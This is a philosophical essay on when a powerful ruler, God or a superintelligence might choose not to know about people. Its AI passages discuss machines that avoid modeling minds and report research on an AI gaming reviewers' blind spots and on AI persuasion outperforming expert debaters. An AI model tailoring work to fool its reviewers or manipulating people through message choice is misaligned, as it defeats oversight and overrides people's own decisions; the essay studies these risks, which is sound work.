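Some reasons not to look depend on imprecise sight. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand, sixty positions and no markings, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the position is even, though it is odd. If the hand is at an even position, she becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd. Someone offers her two bets at 60 cents each, one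 paying a dollar if the position is odd and the other if it is even. Before looking she would buy neither, but after looking she will always buy the losing one, so she should refuse to look. The example works only if she can't tell which three positions remain possible, since otherwise she could infer that the hand is at the middle one. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can be like that, but an agent with perfect sight would not face this problem.

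The theorem also assumes that the agent's choices are not evidence about the facts it is trying to learn. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take the $1,000 in an open one. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good the news of it would be, so they take only the closed box. Skyrms adds the offer of a peek inside, and supposes that the experimenter is just as accurate about people who get this offer. An evidential decision theorist would refuse, because he would take both boxes whatever he saw, which would be a sign that the closed box was empty. This matters to a ruler only if someone else is good at predicting what the ruler will do.

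The remaining assumption is that looking changes only what the agent knows. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. Knowing something doesn't alter it in this way, but people do change their behavior when they know that someone can foresee it, so knowledge of the future is most dangerous to a ruler when others know the ruler has it.

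### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and whoever swerves loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. Let the players be Jones and the ruler, and rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the ruler's ranking first:

| | Jones swerves | Jones drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruler swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Ruler drives straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

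Suppose Jones knows that the ruler can foresee what he will do. If Jones swerves, the ruler will foresee it and drive straight, and Jones will get 2. If Jones drives straight, the ruler will foresee that and swerve, because swerving gets the ruler 2 and driving straight gets 1, and Jones will get 4. So Jones drives straight, and the ruler has to swerve.

Brams (2007) calls this the paradox of omniscience in *Superior Beings*, a game-theoretic study of God-like players first published in 1983. There are 78 different games in which two players have two options each and each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. In the chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams finds the paradox in only six of them, including Chicken. In these games, an opponent who knows that the other player is omniscient gets his best outcome at that player's expense. Brams suggests in a note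 that this loss simply comes with foreknowledge, which has value of its own.

Brams also thinks that different rules may remove the omniscient player's disadvantage. If the players can keep moving and countermoving after their first choices, the outcome in which both swerve becomes stable for players who think far enough ahead. Jordan (2023), however, argues in *Game theory and omniscience* that the paradox has no resolution in what he calls normal games. He adds that omniscience isn't the only divine property that puts a player at a disadvantage in these games.

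The ruler could gain by choosing not to know what Jones will do, but it would gain more by knowing while Jones thinks that it doesn't. If we treat the rankings as amounts and neither player can predict the other, one equilibrium is for each to swerve half the time. The ruler then expects 2.5, compared with the 2 it gets when Jones knows that it can foresee his choice. But once Jones has made up his mind in the belief that the ruler is ignorant, the ruler would do better still by looking. Half the time it would find him swerving and get 4, and half the time it would find him driving straight and get 2, for an average of 3.

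Good's theorem still holds here. Jones's choice depends on whether he thinks the ruler will look, so looking openly can change what Jones does, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. It does support looking secretly, which doesn't affect his choice.

Ignorance is also a roundabout way to solve the ruler's problem, which is that it will give way if it foresees Jones driving straight. If the ruler could bind itself to drive straight whatever it foresaw, and Jones knew that, Jones would swerve and the ruler would get 4 without giving up its knowledge. But a good ruler might be unable to make that threat convincing, since Jones would know how much it would hate to crash into him.

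### Leaving Jones to his work

An agent can also have friendlier reasons to stay ignorant. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies a boss who has the right to overrule a subordinate but may not know enough to use it. Each can work to find out what the possible projects are worth. If the boss finds out, she picks her own favorite. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his favorite, and she approves it because picking blindly would be worse.

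Let E be the probability that the boss finds out, and let b be what the subordinate's favorite project is worth to him. His effort makes a difference only if she doesn't find out, so an increase in his chance of success is worth the size of that increase times (1 − E) × b to him. If she is as likely as not to find out, his reward for trying is half what it would be if she never looked. If she is certain to find out, as an omniscient boss would be, he has no reason to try.

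Suppose Jones has stayed at home after all, and the ruler has asked him to plan a town library. If the ruler leaves him alone, he works hard and the library is worth 8 to the ruler. Once he has finished, the ruler could study his plans and rearrange them to suit itself. The library would then be worth 9 to the ruler, but Jones would lose the parts he cared about. If Jones expects this, he won't work hard, and the library will be worth only 6 to the ruler.

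Before Jones starts, the ruler would rather never look at the plans, since it prefers 8 to 6. After he has finished, it would rather look, since it prefers 9 to 8. Jones can foresee this change, so the ruler needs some way to bind itself, because its initial intention not to look will not reassure him.

Aghion and Tirole illustrate this with a boss who would like to commit herself to playing golf instead of supervising. Nobody would believe her, because when the time came she would prefer to supervise. Instead, she can take on so many subordinates that she has no time to check up on them. They show that a firm always profits from overloading its boss to some extent, meaning that one more employee would lower profits if the others did not respond by working harder. An omniscient ruler could not use this method, because no number of subordinates would make it too busy to look.

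There are other ways to encourage Jones that don't require ignorance. A boss who deals with a long series of subordinates can earn a reputation for overruling them only in important matters, though Aghion and Tirole note that this wouldn't be credible if she dealt with only one subordinate once. She could also hand over the right to decide. In their basic model, a subordinate who has that right is always glad for the boss to be better informed, because she can no longer overrule him but might have something useful to tell him. The ruler could likewise let Jones make the final decision about the library and then read every draft. It would give up control, which is a serious loss if Jones might choose something terrible.

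The model also fits a human boss better than it fits God. The boss needs her subordinate because he may know something she doesn't. A ruler that already knows which library is best doesn't need Jones to find out, so the figure of 6 is hard to explain unless Jones's work has value apart from the information it produces. Perhaps it is good for Jones to plan a library, or for a town to have one that its own people planned. Many theists would say something similar about why God lets people run their own lives.

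Aghion and Tirole credit earlier economists with observing that a boss can know too much. Riordan, for example, argued that information lets a boss seize the returns on her subordinates' investments, and Cremer that close monitoring weakens a worker's incentive to prove his ability. But Aghion and Tirole also describe a large class of cases in which ignorance has no such benefit. When everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement or cheating on taxes, more checking makes people behave better. The benefits of ignorance are therefore a reason not to look over Jones's shoulder while he plans a library, but they give the ruler no reason to ignore what his colleague is planning.

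### Ignorance for the ruler's own sake

An agent can also use ignorance to control itself. Carrillo and Mariotti, in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000), consider people who give too much weight to immediate pleasures and know that they will continue to. A woman who thinks that smoking is extremely dangerous might decline to find out exactly how dangerous it is, because if the risk turned out to be lower than she thought, she might start to smoke, and she doesn't want her future self to do that. An examiner who doubts his own impartiality does something similar when he marks papers without seeing the names.

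The wish to avoid temptation can be a lasting motive, because it guards against a weakness that the agent expects to keep. Rulers who play favorites or meddle can have this motive, but a ruler who always does what it has most reason to do cannot. God, as most theists conceive of him, is in no danger of temptation.

Ignorance can also be worth having for its own sake. People don't want to know how a novel ends before they read it, and a ruler might enjoy Jones's company more if Jones could surprise it. Or it might think that looking into his intentions is an intrusion that wrongs him, like reading his diary, even if it does him good. Good's theorem is compatible with either attitude, because an agent that minds knowing doesn't regard the information as free. If the ruler counts the intrusion as a loss of 9, it should refuse to look into the colleague's plans, since looking would save only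 8. Pure curiosity, on the other hand, could be a reason to look. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) treats the value of evidence for having accurate beliefs separately from its value for making decisions.

In principle, an agent could care about nothing that the information would help with, and so never have a reason to look. But a good ruler cares whether Jones gets hurt, which gives it one. Unless it gives infinite weight to avoiding intrusion, some harm would be bad enough to outweigh that concern.

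### Emergencies

How bad the harm has to be to justify looking depends on what the ruler gains by not looking. Suppose that it can't investigate the colleague without also seeing Jones's plans for the library, and that Jones knows this. Looking then reduces the library's value from 8 to 6, a loss of 2. When the chance of an attack is 20%, looking saves 8, so the ruler should look. When the chance is 2%, a ruler that doesn't look should say nothing and accept an average loss of 2. Looking would reduce that loss to 0.2, a saving of only 1.8, so the ruler shouldn't look.

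The threshold falls as the harm gets worse. If the attack would do 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, a chance of one in 1,000 would be enough to justify looking.

Sometimes a ruler can protect people without knowing much about them. In the example, looking can save at most 10, because the ruler could always warn Jones without looking. Locks and vaccinations also protect people from burglars and diseases that nobody has to identify beforehand. The better the general precautions, the less the ruler loses by not looking. But Jones can't spend his life in hiding, and for many harms, no precaution is practical to take all the time.

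If the ruler compromised by looking only in emergencies, it would still have to watch everyone to catch them all. It can't tell whether the chance of an attack is 2% or 20% without paying attention to what the colleague is up to, and it can't know beforehand which colleague to watch.

The agent could instead wait until someone calls for help, as the fire brigade does. This works when the victims can see the danger coming but fails when they can't, which is when a well-informed ruler would be most useful. If someone is planning to poison the town's water, nobody will call until people are sick.

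Or the ruler could rely on an alarm that detects only danger, as a smoke alarm does while telling a landlord almost nothing about how the tenants live. This is the most promising arrangement, and it may be all the ruler needs where a danger has a distinctive physical sign. Planned violence rarely has one. Its signs are in what people say, buy and search for, and anything that could pick out the one real plan among thousands of angry remarks would have to understand a great deal about the people who made them. Somebody would then know those things, even if it wasn't the ruler. An alarm's silence is also informative, like that of the angel who holds back bad news.

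In *Divine Eternity*, Mawson tells a story that shows what God might miss by not knowing the future. An Austrian woman in danger of miscarrying prays for her unborn child, and God, who doesn't know what free people will do, saves it. He knows that the child might grow up to do terrible harm, but that this is extremely unlikely. The child becomes the dictator of Nazi Germany. Mawson concludes that a God who lacks foreknowledge can be sure that he means well but not that he does good, which is partly a matter of luck.

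Mawson's target is the open theist's God, who can't know how the child will turn out. The story is more troubling if God could have known and chose not to. The information would have value even if a terrible future were very unlikely. If there was a one in ten million chance of a future with sixty million deaths, saving the child would lead to six deaths on average for the one life saved.

A defender of Willard's God can partly answer this by saying that God lost nothing by not looking. He couldn't have used the sight of the dictator to let the child die, just as he couldn't use the sight of Jones falling ill abroad to keep Jones at home. Before deciding whether to save the child, he would have needed to learn what it *would* do if it lived.

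But this answer doesn't cover the later years. By the early 1930s the man's intentions were a present fact, and Willard's God knows the present, so he had no need to look into the future. To leave the man's choices entirely open, God would also have had to avoid forecasting them, when a forecast would have been most useful. If he had looked ahead, then on Willard's own reasoning the man would not have chosen freely. A God who looks ahead in emergencies would take away the freedom of the people whose choices do the most damage, and perhaps some of their guilt.

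### Following a rule

The ruler could reply that it shouldn't decide these questions one at a time. A Catholic priest may not repeat what he hears in confession, even to prevent a murder. Breaking the rule once might save a life. But if priests were willing to break it, people planning murders would stop confessing, and priests would lose the chance to talk them out of it.

Suppose the ruler governs a thousand people like Jones, and each of them does work worth 2 units more to the ruler each year if it never looks. Never looking then gains the ruler 2,000 units a year. If never looking also allows ten attacks a year that the ruler would otherwise have prevented, each doing 100 units of harm, the harm comes to about 1,000 units. The rule is worth keeping overall, although looking would have been better in each of the ten cases.

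The standard objection goes back to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who in 1956 accused some utilitarians of "rule worship". If the point of a rule is the good it does, why follow it when breaking it would plainly do more good? The ruler can answer that people would find out, and that the loss of their trust would outweigh the life saved. But that answer fails if they wouldn't find out, and the ruler is then in the same position as the driver who can look without Jones's knowing.

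A better answer is that the good comes from the ruler's being the sort of agent that would never look. People work as they do because they think it is that sort of agent, and they might be able to tell if it were prepared to make secret exceptions. This supports becoming such an agent, if the ruler can and if others can see its character. But it doesn't show that a ruler that isn't yet such an agent has any reason to keep the rule tonight, when the colleague is on his way to Jones's house.

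The ruler might do better with a different rule, such as "Look for planned killings, and do nothing with anything else you learn." A thousand people planning libraries would have little reason to stop because the ruler looks out for murderers, as long as they believed that it left libraries alone. The reputation that Aghion and Tirole describe, for overruling people only in important matters, has the same advantage. This rule might keep most of the 2,000 and prevent most of the attacks. But the ruler would then have the knowledge and restrict how it used it, which is closer to having two minds than to refusing to look.

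So the argument from rules is weakest as a justification for total ignorance. It is stronger if people would object to the looking itself, whatever the ruler did with the results, or if nobody could trust the ruler not to use what it learned. Both conditions are plausible for human governments.

### Whether "I didn't know" is an excuse

Suppose the ruler refuses to look, and the colleague attacks Jones. The ruler didn't know about the plan, which would ordinarily be a good excuse. The question is whether it still is when the ignorance was deliberate.

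Philosophers discuss this as culpable ignorance. In her 1983 paper "Culpable Ignorance", Holly Smith describes a doctor who treats a premature baby with a high concentration of oxygen and blinds it. A recent issue of a medical journal had explained the danger, but he hadn't read it. Smith separates the earlier act by which someone makes or leaves himself ignorant, which she calls the "benighting act", from the later harmful act that he does in ignorance. The doctor is clearly open to blame for not reading the journal, but it is harder to say whether he is also to blame for blinding the baby or was only unluckier than the other doctors who didn't read it.

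Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that, roughly, someone who does wrong in ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance traces back to something he did while knowing it was wrong. This view excuses many careless people, who never thought about what they were neglecting. It gives much less of an excuse to the ruler, who thought carefully about the matter, knew that people might get hurt, and decided not to look.

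The ruler can still say that its decision was right, but "I didn't know" adds nothing to its defense. If the chance of an attack was 2%, and looking would have ruined more than it saved, then the ruler's justification is that not looking was the better policy. It would have to say the same if Jones asked beforehand why nobody was protecting him. If the chance was 20%, the ruler had no such justification, and ignorance doesn't supply one.

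Swinburne's God has to justify creating free people, but he doesn't also have to justify failing to foresee what a particular one of them did, because he can't know what free people will do. Willard's God has to justify both, since he could have looked and the people would still have existed.

Criminal courts in several countries take a similar view of people. They treat someone who strongly suspects that a suitcase contains drugs, and deliberately avoids opening it, much as if he knew. They do this partly because ignorance is so often convenient.

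Experiments suggest the suspicion is fair. In a design that Jason Dana and colleagues introduced in 2007, a participant chooses between $6 and $5 for herself. Her choice also determines whether a stranger gets $1 or $5, but she doesn't know which option is better for the stranger unless she clicks a button, which is free. Linh Vu and colleagues, in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), pooled 22 papers on such choices, with more than 6,500 participants. About 40% of the participants chose not to find out. People who could avoid the information were 15.6 percentage points less likely to act generously than people who got it automatically.

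Some of that 40% may have been lazy or inattentive rather than looking for an excuse, and the sums were small. Still, it would be odd for the button to make so much difference if no one had wanted an excuse. A participant who doesn't click can take the $6 and tell herself that it may have been the better option for the stranger too.

The ruler has something to gain in the same way, since it never has to pay for the warning if it doesn't know about the colleague. It could remove the suspicion by paying as much as it would have paid had it known, for example by compensating everyone hurt because it didn't look. Anyone who doubts its motives could then at least check whether it still preferred not to know when that saved it nothing.

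## What a superintelligence would be declining to do

A superintelligence that refused to look into Jones's life would not have Willard's reason for refusing, because it could only forecast what Jones will do, and a forecast leaves him free to do otherwise. People who want an AI to know less about us have other reasons, each of which supports a different kind of refusal. They worry that it would manipulate us, that a detailed enough model of a person would itself be a person, or that forecasting people takes away something they need to run their own lives.

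### Four refusals

On the evening before Jones answers, a machine that had "chosen not to know" about him might have refused any of four things.

| The machine refuses to | So it would not | But it could still |
|---|---|---|
| keep a detailed model of Jones | store a profile that shows how he would react to almost anything | know that half the people who get such offers accept |
| forecast his choices | estimate how likely he is to accept | notice that he is unhappy at work |
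| infer hidden facts about him | work out from his shopping that he is ill | expect him to catch his usual train |
| act on a forecast it has made | find a tenant for his house because he will probably leave | know that he will probably leave |

A machine could refuse to do one of these things and still do others. It could use the base rate for offers like Jones's to make a forecast without modeling Jones himself. It could also infer that he is ill without predicting what he will do about it. But if it refuses to forecast his choices, it has no forecast of them to act on.

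A machine that has a forecast but refuses to act on it is exercising restraint. A conscientious juror who is told to disregard a confession leaves it out of her verdict, but she still knows that the defendant confessed. Similarly, a machine that estimates a 98% chance that Jones will accept, and then treats him as though it had no idea, still has its estimate.

Fairness to Jones may require only that the machine not use its forecast. But once the forecast exists, a thief could steal it, a court could demand it, and the machine's owners could change their minds about using it. Never making the forecast would avoid these risks, though anyone who got hold of Jones's letters could still use them to make the same forecast.

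### Not working it out

A God who sees every consequence of what he knows can't know about Jones's language course, house valuation and abandoned job search and still think it an even bet that Jones will accept. A machine can, because it can store facts without drawing conclusions from them. The rules of chess contain all the information needed to work out whether White can always force a win, yet nobody knows the answer. Similarly, the machine could hold the three facts about Jones in separate files, and the 98% estimate wouldn't exist until some program combined them.

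So the machine can be ignorant without losing part of its own past, as a God who forgot Jones's answer would, and without having to avoid the language teacher's class list. It can also consider the question "Will Jones accept?" without learning the answer. Hunt's God would know the answer as soon as he considered the question, but a machine would first have to do some work, which it can choose not to do.

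Hunt might say that a machine able to produce the forecast in a thousandth of a second already knows it, just as John already knows whatever the calculator he carries can work out. That is a good reason not to be impressed when such a machine says it doesn't know. Its ignorance would still matter in practice, because a forecast it hasn't made can't affect how it treats Jones.

A more serious difficulty is that the machine might make the forecast while doing something else. In the conversation *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz describes today's AI as a machine for filling in blanks, such as the next word of a sentence. Suppose Jones has typed "Thank you for your offer, which I am", and the machine suggests the next words. To do this well, it has to estimate whether "delighted to accept" or "sorry to decline" is more likely, and that is a forecast of his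 choice, whatever the program is called. A system trained on Jones's letters might also estimate his chances of leaving as an intermediate step in deciding which advertisements to show him. Designers who want a machine that doesn't forecast Jones therefore have to control its intermediate calculations as well as which questions it answers.

### Machines that don't model minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that is kept from modeling minds in any detail and can use only an approved class of models of them. "Genie" is Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user, and "behaviorist" refers to the psychologists who studied behavior without theorizing about what goes on inside. Such an AI might be superb at engineering but have only a crude idea of people. It would decline to keep a detailed model of Jones, but it could still forecast his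 choice from a crude one.

The restriction is supposed to stop the AI from manipulating its programmers and from creating persons inside its own calculations, and to make it somewhat harder for the AI to improve itself. Arbital describes two ways to build it. One AI would detect when a problem was turning into a problem about minds and use only approved models for that part. The other would have a known, fixed algorithm and deliberately limited abilities, and people would approve each new subject it studied. This approval would take a lot of vigilance, especially if the AI requested a new subject involving people every second.

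Detecting when a prediction involves modeling people is hard because people affect so much else. The price of copper depends on what miners, builders and speculators decide, so an AI that models the price in enough detail may end up modeling them. To avoid modeling minds, the AI has to recognize their influence wherever it appears. This is a mild version of Watson's problem, since the AI needs to know what people are and what they affect, but not what Jones will do.

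A commenter on the proposal finds it hard to imagine an AI that stays more or less under control until it starts thinking about people. The commenter says something would be deeply wrong with such an AI, and that the flaw would probably cause trouble some other way. This is a good objection if the worry is that the AI is hostile.

This objection has less force against *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, because its main argument doesn't depend on the AI being hostile. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its transit system, and reviewers first check the designs it produces for imaginary cities. If the AI knows about trains but nothing about the reviewers, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If the AI has a model of what reviewers approve of, the design may look good because the AI has fitted it to their judgment. Kumar and Garrabrant compare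 this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material.

Suppose half of the designs are bad, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then 90% likely to be good. If the AI learns the reviewers' blind spots and they then approve 90% of the bad designs too, an approved design is only 50% likely to be good, the same as before the review.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary bugs. An AI meant to solve puzzles will fail at them if it has a plus sign where there should be a minus. The same mistake in an AI meant to satisfy human preferences could make it pursue whatever people most hate. Kumar and Garrabrant also think a system that models people accurately is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them, because a good psychological model would help an AI hide things from people or exploit their mistakes.

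They don't claim these arguments are decisive, but they conclude that researchers should put more effort into AI that doesn't model people, an area they considered neglected in 2019. They also admit that avoiding models of people completely would be difficult, because even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it.

### A model that is a person

Bostrom's worry in *Superintelligence* (2014) is for the people inside the machine. He imagines an AI that runs vast numbers of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology and deletes them when it has finished. He calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computation "mind crime". Applied to Jones, the argument goes roughly like this:

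1. Jones is a conscious person because of how the processes in his brain are organized, and not because of what his brain is made of.
2. A detailed enough simulation of Jones would contain processes organized in the same way.
3. So the simulation would be a conscious person.
4. A machine that told the simulation a thousand times that it had lost its job, to see how Jones would take the news, and then deleted it, would be doing something terrible to a person.

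Many people reject step 1. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, and perhaps a simulated mind doesn't feel anything. Someone unsure about step 1 still has a reason to avoid running the simulation, given how bad it would be if the step were true.

Step 2 applies only to very detailed models. Smith correctly predicted what Jones would do from three facts, with a forecast of 98%, without copying any of Jones's mind or creating a second Jones. The argument therefore matters when a machine is predicting how Jones would react to something unprecedented and can't learn much from how similar people have behaved, but it doesn't affect most forecasting.

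The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard called a "nonperson predicate", a test that clears a program to run only if the program is definitely not a person. The test may wrongly reject harmless programs. Because it examines a program before the program runs, a machine can reject a simulation of Jones without learning what the simulation would have shown. A test that rejected every program would be safe but useless. According to Arbital, a behaviorist genie would need a test that resists loopholes and still clears enough harmless programs to build a whole AI out of them.

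### The case against being predicted

Véliz objects to forecasts of people even when no simulation is involved. She summarizes her 2026 book *Prophecy* in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*. Unlike a rain forecast, a forecast about people changes what they expect and so what they do. Her example in McBrien, Véliz and Patja's *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (2026) is telling a student that he is terrible and will fail. She thinks many predictions are "veiled commands". She doesn't object to weather apps, or to using AI to predict how molecules will interact.

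Her most worrying case, which she describes to Green, is an algorithm that screens job applicants. If one company's algorithm judges someone unemployable, other companies' algorithms probably will too, because they all use much the same data. The applicant doesn't get a job, and the first company can then claim that its algorithm was right.

Suppose Jones has an unusual CV and an even chance of passing each company's screening. If ten companies judge him independently, the chance that all ten reject him is 1 in 1,024. If all ten use the same algorithm, it is 1 in 2. Everyone the algorithm rejects then stays out of work, so its record looks perfect.

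Véliz goes further, saying that if we could accurately forecast people's fates, we would be much closer to "turning human beings into things". In her view, when we get better at predicting people, it is because we are determining what they will do. She points out that the easiest way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to put him in jail. Jail shows that controlling people makes them predictable, but not that they are predictable only when controlled, since Smith predicted Jones just by knowing him well.

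One of her examples also shows that forecasts can push people the other way. Before their 1971 fight, Muhammad Ali predicted that Joe Frazier would be no contest for him. Véliz says this spurred Frazier to fight harder, and Frazier won. Either way, a forecast changes what people do only if someone hears it or acts on it. The harms that Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove list in a passage on TeachPrivacy, where people lose their liberty, jobs or loans because of things they haven't done, also depend on someone hearing or acting on a forecast. So these cases count most directly against acting on forecasts. They count against making forecasts only if whoever has one is likely to use it, which is a fair assumption for companies and governments.

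In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, the legal scholar Hildebrandt (2019) calls the self "incomputable" because a person's life can be turned into data in several ways, each describing a different person. She does not mean that forecasts of people must fail. Jones's records might show a man who loves travel or a man who wants to get away from a colleague. Jones has to work out for himself which he is, partly in response to how other people treat him, and Hildebrandt thinks that doing so makes him an agent. A system that picks one description and arranges his surroundings to fit it leaves him less to work out.

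Hildebrandt adds that the description needn't be correct to have this effect. If the machine wrongly concludes that Jones is desperate to leave and shows him only jobs and houses abroad, he may well go. She proposes letting the people a system affects help design it and dispute its conclusions, which is nearly the opposite of having the system know nothing about them.

### Two honest messages

Manipulation is the clearest case for ignorance, because a machine could manipulate people without lying. Suppose Jones has a heart condition and is deciding whether to have surgery. His AI adviser could truthfully tell him either that 90 of every 100 patients are alive five years after the operation or that 10 of every 100 are dead by then. It forecasts a 90% chance that he will accept the surgery if he gets the first message and a 40% chance if he gets the second.

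An adviser that knows this can largely pick the outcome by picking the message. Jones still has libertarian freedom, since he could refuse after either one. But a superintelligence could compare thousands of honest messages, and if it found one that would get his consent 99% of the time and another that would get it 1% of the time, it would in effect be making the decision for him.

An adviser that hasn't forecast Jones's reactions still has to tell him something. If it tosses a coin to choose between the two messages, Jones will accept with probability 65%, and the wording will influence him just as much as before. The adviser's ignorance ensures only that this influence doesn't depend on what the adviser wants him to do.

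A rule for choosing messages could ensure the same thing. We can check such a rule by asking whether the adviser would have sent the same message if the two forecasts had been swapped. If so, the forecasts played no part in its choice. "Always give both figures" and "Use the hospital's standard leaflet" both pass this check, even if the adviser knows exactly how Jones will respond. If the adviser is a machine, we could run the check by giving a copy of it the swapped forecasts.

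Ignorance also isn't enough to keep the adviser from steering patients. Suppose its makers reward it whenever a patient agrees to surgery. It will come to favor the message about survivors because that message has worked. It can then steer Jones without knowing anything about him or forecasting what he or anyone else will do.

The trouble with the rule is that a good doctor sometimes chooses her words for their effect. If Jones panics at the word "dead", the message about deaths may make him turn down an operation he would want if he were calm. A looser rule could let the adviser send whatever message leads Jones to the choice he would make with full understanding, but then the adviser decides what that choice is. A better rule might be to send the message after which Jones could most accurately answer questions about the risks. The adviser would have to model what Jones understands, but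 wouldn't have to forecast what he will decide.

Recent experiments give some idea of how well a rule about messages can work. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders talk by text with thousands of people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite competitive debaters, who researched the issues in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, shifted people's views by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters came back after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they shifted views by 9.7 points, and the AI still shifted them by 4.1 points more.

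The researchers then limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without these limits, it had written almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Most of its advantage seems to have come from the number of claims.

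A rule about messages took away the AI's lead over the experts without making the AI ignorant of anything. But under the rule it was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, which is a lot of influence to have over a patient. The experiments also didn't compare an AI that had a detailed model of each person with one that didn't, so we can't tell from them how much more persuasive a superintelligence would become by modeling Jones.

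They do suggest that requiring honesty would not be enough. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly could not tell them apart. An adviser that wanted Jones to have the surgery could give him a large number of true claims, all favorable to it. The rule would also have to cover how many claims the adviser makes and which ones it leaves out.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had mostly worn off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about opinions, which people can revise, but it doesn't help someone who has already had the operation, or who needed it and turned it down. In a further experiment, the AI persuaded people to give away more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did, raising donations by an average of 21 pence compared with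 the fundraisers' 7. Months later the researchers found no effect on new donations, but the charity still had the money people had already given.

### What people would lose

A machine that refuses to model people may not know what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how anyone would put such a system to good use. Even if it could prove any theorem or build anything atom by atom, somebody would still have to turn what people want into tasks that don't refer to people. It is also an open question whether the machine could be competent at tasks that do involve people.

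A machine that asks people what they want still has to model them a little to understand their answers. If Jones asks for a quiet house, the machine has to know whether church bells would bother him, and he may not think to mention them. People also ask for things they later regret, and a machine that doesn't forecast their choices can't warn them.

Refusing to infer hidden facts would do the most harm when someone is in danger and doesn't realize it. Jones might call the machine to book a taxi, slurring his words and losing track of the address. A machine that draws no conclusions about his health would ask him to repeat the address, and so would a machine that had worked out he was having a stroke but had a rule against acting on what it infers about people.

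## Whether a capable system can do without a model of the people it affects

A machine that only books taxis can book one for Jones without drawing conclusions about his health. A superintelligence would have many tasks, and several theorems suggest that an agent can't do a wide enough range of them well without a model of whatever they involve. If that holds when the tasks involve people, nobody could build a very capable machine that had no model of Jones.

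### Good regulators

The best-known theorem of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered anything that keeps an outcome steady, as a heating controller does for the temperature of a house. The outcome depends on the state of the system (here, the weather) and on the regulator's response (the heater's setting). They call a regulator optimal if the outcomes vary as little as possible, and they measure the variation by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. Applied to the heater, their proof goes like this:

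1. Suppose that on mild days an optimal controller sometimes turns the heater on and sometimes leaves it off, and that the house ends up at 25 degrees in the first case and 20 in the second.
2. If the controller always did whatever leads to the temperature that is more common overall, the temperature would vary less.
3. So the controller wasn't optimal. An optimal one produces a single temperature for each kind of weather.
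4. If two settings produce the same temperature in the same weather, the controller can drop one of them and do just as well.
5. So the simplest optimal controller has exactly one setting for each kind of weather.

The controller is a "model" of the weather only in the sense that the weather determines what the controller does. Conant and Ashby grant that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, but call those "unnecessarily complex". Their definition of success is odd, since a house that is always at 5 degrees counts as perfectly regulated.

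A regulator can meet the 1970 paper's definition of a model without representing anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator that does the same thing in every state still qualifies. If the best traffic lights for a town changed every thirty seconds whatever the drivers did, they would count as a model of the drivers. According to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations, and people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

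John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, says *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* has possibly the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a math paper. His *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives conditions under which a regulator does have to build a model. The regulator must make optimal decisions. It must receive its information in two parts, so that it has to remember something from the first until the second arrives, and it must store no more than its decisions require. The second part must determine which task the regulator faces, and the range of possible tasks must be wide enough.

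Suppose an assistant reads Jones's letters today, must keep its notes as short as possible, and will learn its task tomorrow. The task may be to accept or decline a bet, at any price, that Jones will take the post abroad. If the letters justify 98% confidence, the assistant should accept a bet that costs 96 cents and pays a dollar, but if they justify 94%, it should decline, so its notes must differ between the two cases. Letters that justify the same confidence lead to the same decision at every price, so the shortest notes will be the same for all of them. The notes therefore record, in some code, exactly how likely Jones is to accept the post, given the letters.

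If tomorrow's only possible task were to look up the last bus, the assistant's notes could be blank. With enough storage, the assistant could also keep the letters and make no estimate until a task required one. So under Wentworth's theorem, a machine can hold the evidence about Jones without the forecast, but only until it gets a task that depends on Jones.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment. But the beliefs may be trivial, and the observer supplies the interpretation. The theorem helps to explain how simple robots can do their jobs with no apparent model, but it gives the people a machine affects no reason to think that the machine knows anything about them.

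### Agents with many goals

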